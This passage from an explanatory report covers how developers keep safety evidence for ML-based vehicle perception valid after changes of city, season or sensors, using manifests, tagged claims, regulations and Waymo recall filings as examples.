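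Random sampling gives some protection against conditions missing from the developer's list. If the developer draws test encounters at random from everything that happens in a stratum, the test will include these conditions about as often as they occur. If the miss rate for the stratum is at most 0.1 per cent, the miss rate can be at most 0.2 per cent for a condition that makes up half of the encounters, but it can be as high as 10 per cent for one that makes up 1 per cent. A test that skips the few days of Carnival would also contain no costumes.

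The developer can also estimate how much the list leaves out. If reviewers watch 3,000 random, independent encounters and find no unlisted condition that could affect detection, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of encounters contain one that reviewers would recognise. Reviewers might overlook a change that people hardly notice but that affects a detector, such as a switch to a camera that brightens shadows.

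## When the region or the sensors change after approval

An assurance case covers one version of a vehicle in one ODD. Suppose the shuttle has approval to run in Karlsruhe from spring to autumn with one sensor rig. Its developer may later want to add Ithaca, run it through the winter, lower the cameras or fit a different lidar. Repeating every test after each change would be expensive, but the old results may no longer apply. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration is still valid after a material change.

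In a change impact analysis, the developer works out which evidence a change invalidates by tracing the change through the requirements, the data, the model and the argument. If the cameras move down by 50 cm, for example, the developer might find the following.

- Requirements: the permitted miss rate stays the same, but a lower camera sees less over parked cars, so the shuttle may have to pass them more slowly.
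- Data: the recorded images show the street from the old height.
- Model: a detector that learned the old geometry may misjudge distances, so it probably needs retraining.
- Argument: every claim that relies on a test with the old rig loses its support until the developer repeats the test.

### Tracking the versions behind each result

Developers traditionally do this analysis by hand, reading the argument and checking each piece of evidence. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes automating part of it. The approach assumes that the argument is written in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses a diagram where broad claims branch into narrower ones that end in evidence.

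Each piece of evidence gets a manifest, which lists the inputs that produced it and their version numbers. Software compares each manifest with the current versions and marks the evidence as out of date if an input has changed, for example from version 1.0 to 1.1.

Jaradat and Graydon illustrate this with a system that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles. An engineer moves one task from its own software thread to another and updates the architecture document. An earlier analysis had shown that the threads could not block one another. Its manifest still lists the old document, so the software would flag that analysis to be repeated. The check can also follow indirect inputs, for instance from a component's life test to a failure analysis that used the result, and then to a fault tree based on that analysis. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet implemented the method or tried it on a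 real change.

For the shuttle, the manifest of a pedestrian test could list the model, the recordings, the labelling rules and the camera calibration. Lowering the cameras changes the calibration file, so the check would flag the test. The check would miss the arrival of winter, which changes none of these files, unless the developer also listed the permitted seasons and places as a separate, versioned input.

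### What retraining changes

A manifest is less helpful when the developer retrains the model. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so snow images added for the winter can also change what the shuttle detects in July. Wei and colleagues' detector, for instance, became less accurate on Waymo when they specialised it for the nuScenes lidar. Every test of the old model is therefore out of date, and the developer can't tell from a list of all the tests how much of the argument needs new work.

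Salay and colleagues designed their safety case to limit that work. Its lowest-level claims state how often the model makes a dangerous error in a single frame under given conditions. After retraining, the developer measures these rates again, and software recalculates the higher-level claims. The list of hazards does not depend on the model, and the labelled test sets can be reused.

Their case study shows how the recalculation works. A vehicle with a lidar detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The tracking software loses the car after nine missed frames in a row, and braking must then stop for five more frames to cause a crash. A dangerous sequence therefore contains at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of such a sequence is at most

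Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Salay and colleagues calculated this for ordinary and crowded scenes, using upper limits from KITTI.

| Scene | Share of scenes | Missed frames | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 4.3% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

Weighting each chance by its share gives a combined limit of 0.01 per cent. Suppose retraining doubles the limit on missed frames in ordinary scenes to 13.4 per cent. The chance of a dangerous sequence in those scenes then rises to 1.2 per cent, which raises the combined limit nearly 120-fold. Retraining can therefore change the final figure greatly even when it directly affects only a few claims.

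The other three kinds of change affect more of the argument. In a city where 30 per cent of scenes are crowded, the combined limit would be about six times as high with the same model. A lidar with 20 scans per second instead of 10 would raise the number of misses needed from 14 to 19, if the tracker still allowed nine. The old test scans would also no longer represent what the detector receives. On snow, the vehicle can't brake as hard, so a shorter interruption could cause a crash and the count would need to be recalculated.

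Reusing a test set also weakens it. Suppose a test passes an inadequate model 5 per cent of the time, and a developer tries 20 inadequate versions on it. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 64 per cent. The developer therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or keep some recordings for a final test.

### Searching the argument for false evidence

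*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method for finding affected evidence by its subject as well as its version. Its example is a driverless factory cart that uses a camera and a learned detector for emergency braking. The cart may be safe in one factory but not in another with narrower corridors or a different operating speed.

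1. Engineers attach semantic tags, such as "braking distance" or "false positive", to each piece of evidence and each assumption in the argument.
2. They rewrite each one as a measurable quantity or a logical formula, so that software can determine whether it is true.
3. When something changes, they search for the relevant tags. The software evaluates the formulas with the new values and highlights those that have become false.

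One of their formulas supports the claim that a false alarm, in which the cart brakes for an object that isn't there, affects only performance and not safety. In simplified form, it is

distance to the follower ≥ follower's longest braking distance → no collision from behind while the cart stops

Winter could undermine a shuttle's safety argument by lengthening the braking distance of the car behind it. Suppose the car follows at 30 km/h with a gap of 10 m. Leaving out the driver's reaction time, its braking distance is v² / (2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration. This is 5.0 m at 7 m/s² on a dry road, and 17.4 m at 2 m/s² on snow. If the safety argument assumes that the car can stop within the gap, that assumption fails on snow, and false alarms become a safety problem even if the detector raises no more of them. An engineer who searched the safety argument only for claims about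 image quality would miss this.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If all the evidence remains valid, the developer updates the stored values and may repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence has become false, the developer collects more data or improves the system until the evidence is valid again. If the structure of the argument no longer fits, people have to revise it. This happens, for example, when a developer replaces a detector that draws boxes with one that labels pixels, because the two make different kinds of error.

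Their prototype links a diagram of the argument to a database and a testing tool, but they don't report how much of the affected evidence it finds. The search depends on how claims are tagged. A claim about what a broken white line means might have the tag "lane marking" but not "country", so a search for "country" before a move to Germany would miss it. A developer could measure this weakness by running the search for past changes whose effects are known and counting how many of the affected claims it returns.

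Finding the invalid evidence doesn't show that the developer made the change correctly. The safety case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl include a separate argument for changes. It has to show that the agreed changes and the infrastructure for making them are adequate, and that the developer implements and deploys the changes correctly.

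### Four changes to one shuttle

The table applies the results of the earlier experiments to the shuttle, assuming the developer has not yet retrained the model. "Void" means the evidence cannot support a claim about the new conditions, though it may still support the original claim about Karlsruhe in summer.

| Existing evidence | New city | First winter | Cameras lowered | Lidar replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
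| Labels | Recheck: the same marking or vehicle may need a different label there | Still valid: snow doesn't change where an object is or what it is | Still valid for 3D boxes; void for outlines in images, which don't fit the new view | Still valid: the objects haven't moved |
| Training data | Recheck: local vehicles, signs and road layouts may be missing | Recheck: snow, bare trees and winter clothing may be missing | Recheck: converted images help some detectors and not others | Recheck: removing beams is easy, but adding them requires guesswork |
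| Test data | Void: no recordings come from the city | Void: no recordings show winter | Void: the images show the old viewpoint | Void for models that use lidar; still valid for those that use only cameras |
| Performance bounds | Void: the tests sampled another place | Void: the tests sampled other seasons | Void: the measured errors belong to the old view | Void for models that use lidar; still valid for those that use only cameras |
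| Runtime monitors | Recheck: unfamiliar buildings may cause false alarms | Recheck: the monitor must now accept permitted snow and still reject worse conditions | Void if the monitor compares images; still valid if it reads only weather data | Void if the monitor compares point clouds; still valid if it reads only weather data |

Labels are more likely than test results to remain usable after these changes. If a developer changes sensors and mounts the old and new ones on the same vehicle, the change requires new drives but much less new labelling. A new city or season requires both new drives and new labelling.

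If the developer then retrains the model for the new conditions, they also need to recheck its results for Karlsruhe in summer. That takes computing time but no new recordings, because the old test set still represents summer conditions in Karlsruhe.

The number of encounters needed for retesting depends on the permitted miss rate, the required confidence and the correlation between encounters, not on Rig Contrastive Distance, the measure that Bader and colleagues calculate from the calibration of two camera rigs. A short distance could justify using results from the old rig only after tests on several pairs of rigs had shown that short distances reliably go with small losses in performance for that detector. The measure also applies only to cameras, not to lidars, cities or seasons.

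### Rules on modification

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in cars, requires an impact analysis for modifications. Its 2018 edition distinguishes between new products, modified products and existing products in a modified environment. A shuttle that moves to another city with unchanged software belongs in the last group, so it still needs the analysis.

Other rules depend more on changes to the product. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects a vehicle's type approval. Driving in a new city or in the first snowfall involves no update, so neither would trigger this assessment.

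Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment. The Act does not carry this provision or Article 42 over into future vehicle rules.

Medicine has a more developed version of advance approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

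A plan for the shuttle could permit new cities in the same country if the model passes a test in each one, with the test size and pass threshold fixed beforehand. It could also permit a lower camera mounting, within a stated range, on the same terms. The approach suits recurring changes that the developer can describe in advance. It would be harder to apply to a first move abroad, because the developer might not yet know which road rules and objects differ.

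### How Waymo describes its own expansion

*Safe, Routine, Ready* describes how Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, prepares its system for a new city. Waymo compares the system's driving with a proven baseline and looks for local differences. Where necessary, it refines the AI, validates the result on roads and in simulation, and distributes it through regular software releases. Waymo says there are fewer local differences with every city.

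The procedure resembles a change impact analysis, but the post gives no thresholds, test sizes or results for individual cities. Elsewhere, Waymo (2025) describes a steering committee and a Safety Board that check whether the remaining risk in new environments stays within preset targets. Setting targets in advance is good practice, but outsiders would need both the targets and the results to judge whether the system met them.

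Waymo's product chief told Fast Company (2025) that preparation had gone faster in Los Angeles than in the first cities, faster in Austin than in Los Angeles, and faster in Atlanta than in Austin. This fits the idea that experience in varied places helps in the next one. But trained staff and ready-made tools can also speed up preparation, so speed is weak evidence about perception.

Company-wide safety figures can also obscure a high crash rate in a new city. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), Waymo's data cover 170 million driverless miles and show it to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Even if that figure is right, it is an average. If a new city contributed 0.5 per cent of the miles and had five times the crash rate of the other cities, the average rate would be only 2 per cent higher than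 if all the cities had the same rate as the others.

### Winter and new sensors at the same time

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* sets out four steps for winter: understanding the conditions, designing a general solution, validating it and expanding gradually. The company treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, with ice and slush as separate road surfaces. It has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places, including upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also uses closed courses to test situations such as lost traction on ice, and simulates rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

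Waymo links its winter programme to its sixth-generation system, which has cameras, radar and lidar with automatic cleaning and heating. The company says its AI can distinguish between snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that vehicles share what they measure with the rest of the local fleet. Waymo's post contains no detection rates for these conditions.

Waymo says more than 100 million driverless miles informed the new system, but most or all of those miles probably came from earlier sensors. The company's filing for a 2025 recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), listed only the fifth generation and stated that equipment outside the recall was not in use on vehicles capable of driverless operation. Data from the older sensors can show how other drivers behave and may provide labelled scenes for conversion, but it cannot show how often the new sensors miss a pedestrian.

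Changing the sensors and the season together makes it harder to trace a later problem to either one. Testing the old and new sensors on the same snowy streets, and the new sensors on streets where the old ones have already passed their tests, would separate the effect of the snow from that of the new sensors.

### What recall filings show

Recall filings are more useful than company posts for studying failures because they give dates, affected software and remedies. The filing closest to a failure caused by local conditions is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at a lower speed. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) adds that the water swept the vehicle into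 Salado Creek. Waymo had begun service in San Antonio only in February, and another of its vehicles had been stranded in floodwater there earlier in April.

The perception system had detected the hazard and the failure was in the response, so a test that counted only detections would have missed it. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems, not just those in San Antonio. The filing does not name the city or give a cause, so it doesn't establish that the move to San Antonio created the defect. Local rain may have exposed a weakness that the systems had everywhere.

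Waymo narrowed the ODD as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where a fast road might flood. The argument therefore depends on forecasts and on knowing which roads flood. Waymo had not yet developed a final remedy when it filed the report.

The 2025 filing shows how a change in one part of the software can cause a failure in another. Waymo's vehicles already had a feature to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as being in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo distributed a correction between 5 and 17 November.

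The filing does not specify whether the change involved retraining. Either way, a manifest that listed the prediction software as an input to the school bus tests would have marked those tests as out of date. Rerunning them would have revealed the fault only if they included a bus that the vehicle appeared to be blocking.

The correction may not have been sufficient. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA later opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the remedy complete. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The number of citations depends on how often someone observes and reports a violation, so it can't replace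 a measured failure rate per encounter with a school bus.

A third filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerns freeways. In it, Waymo describes six events in April 2026 in which its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

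These events show why a correction for one layout needs testing on others, though they don't show that Phoenix and the Bay Area need different models. The closed ramps in Phoenix were marked with signs, and the closed lanes in the Bay Area with cones. The relevant condition for a change impact analysis is therefore how a road closure looks and is marked, which a list organised only by city would leave out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and the company stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on a remedy.
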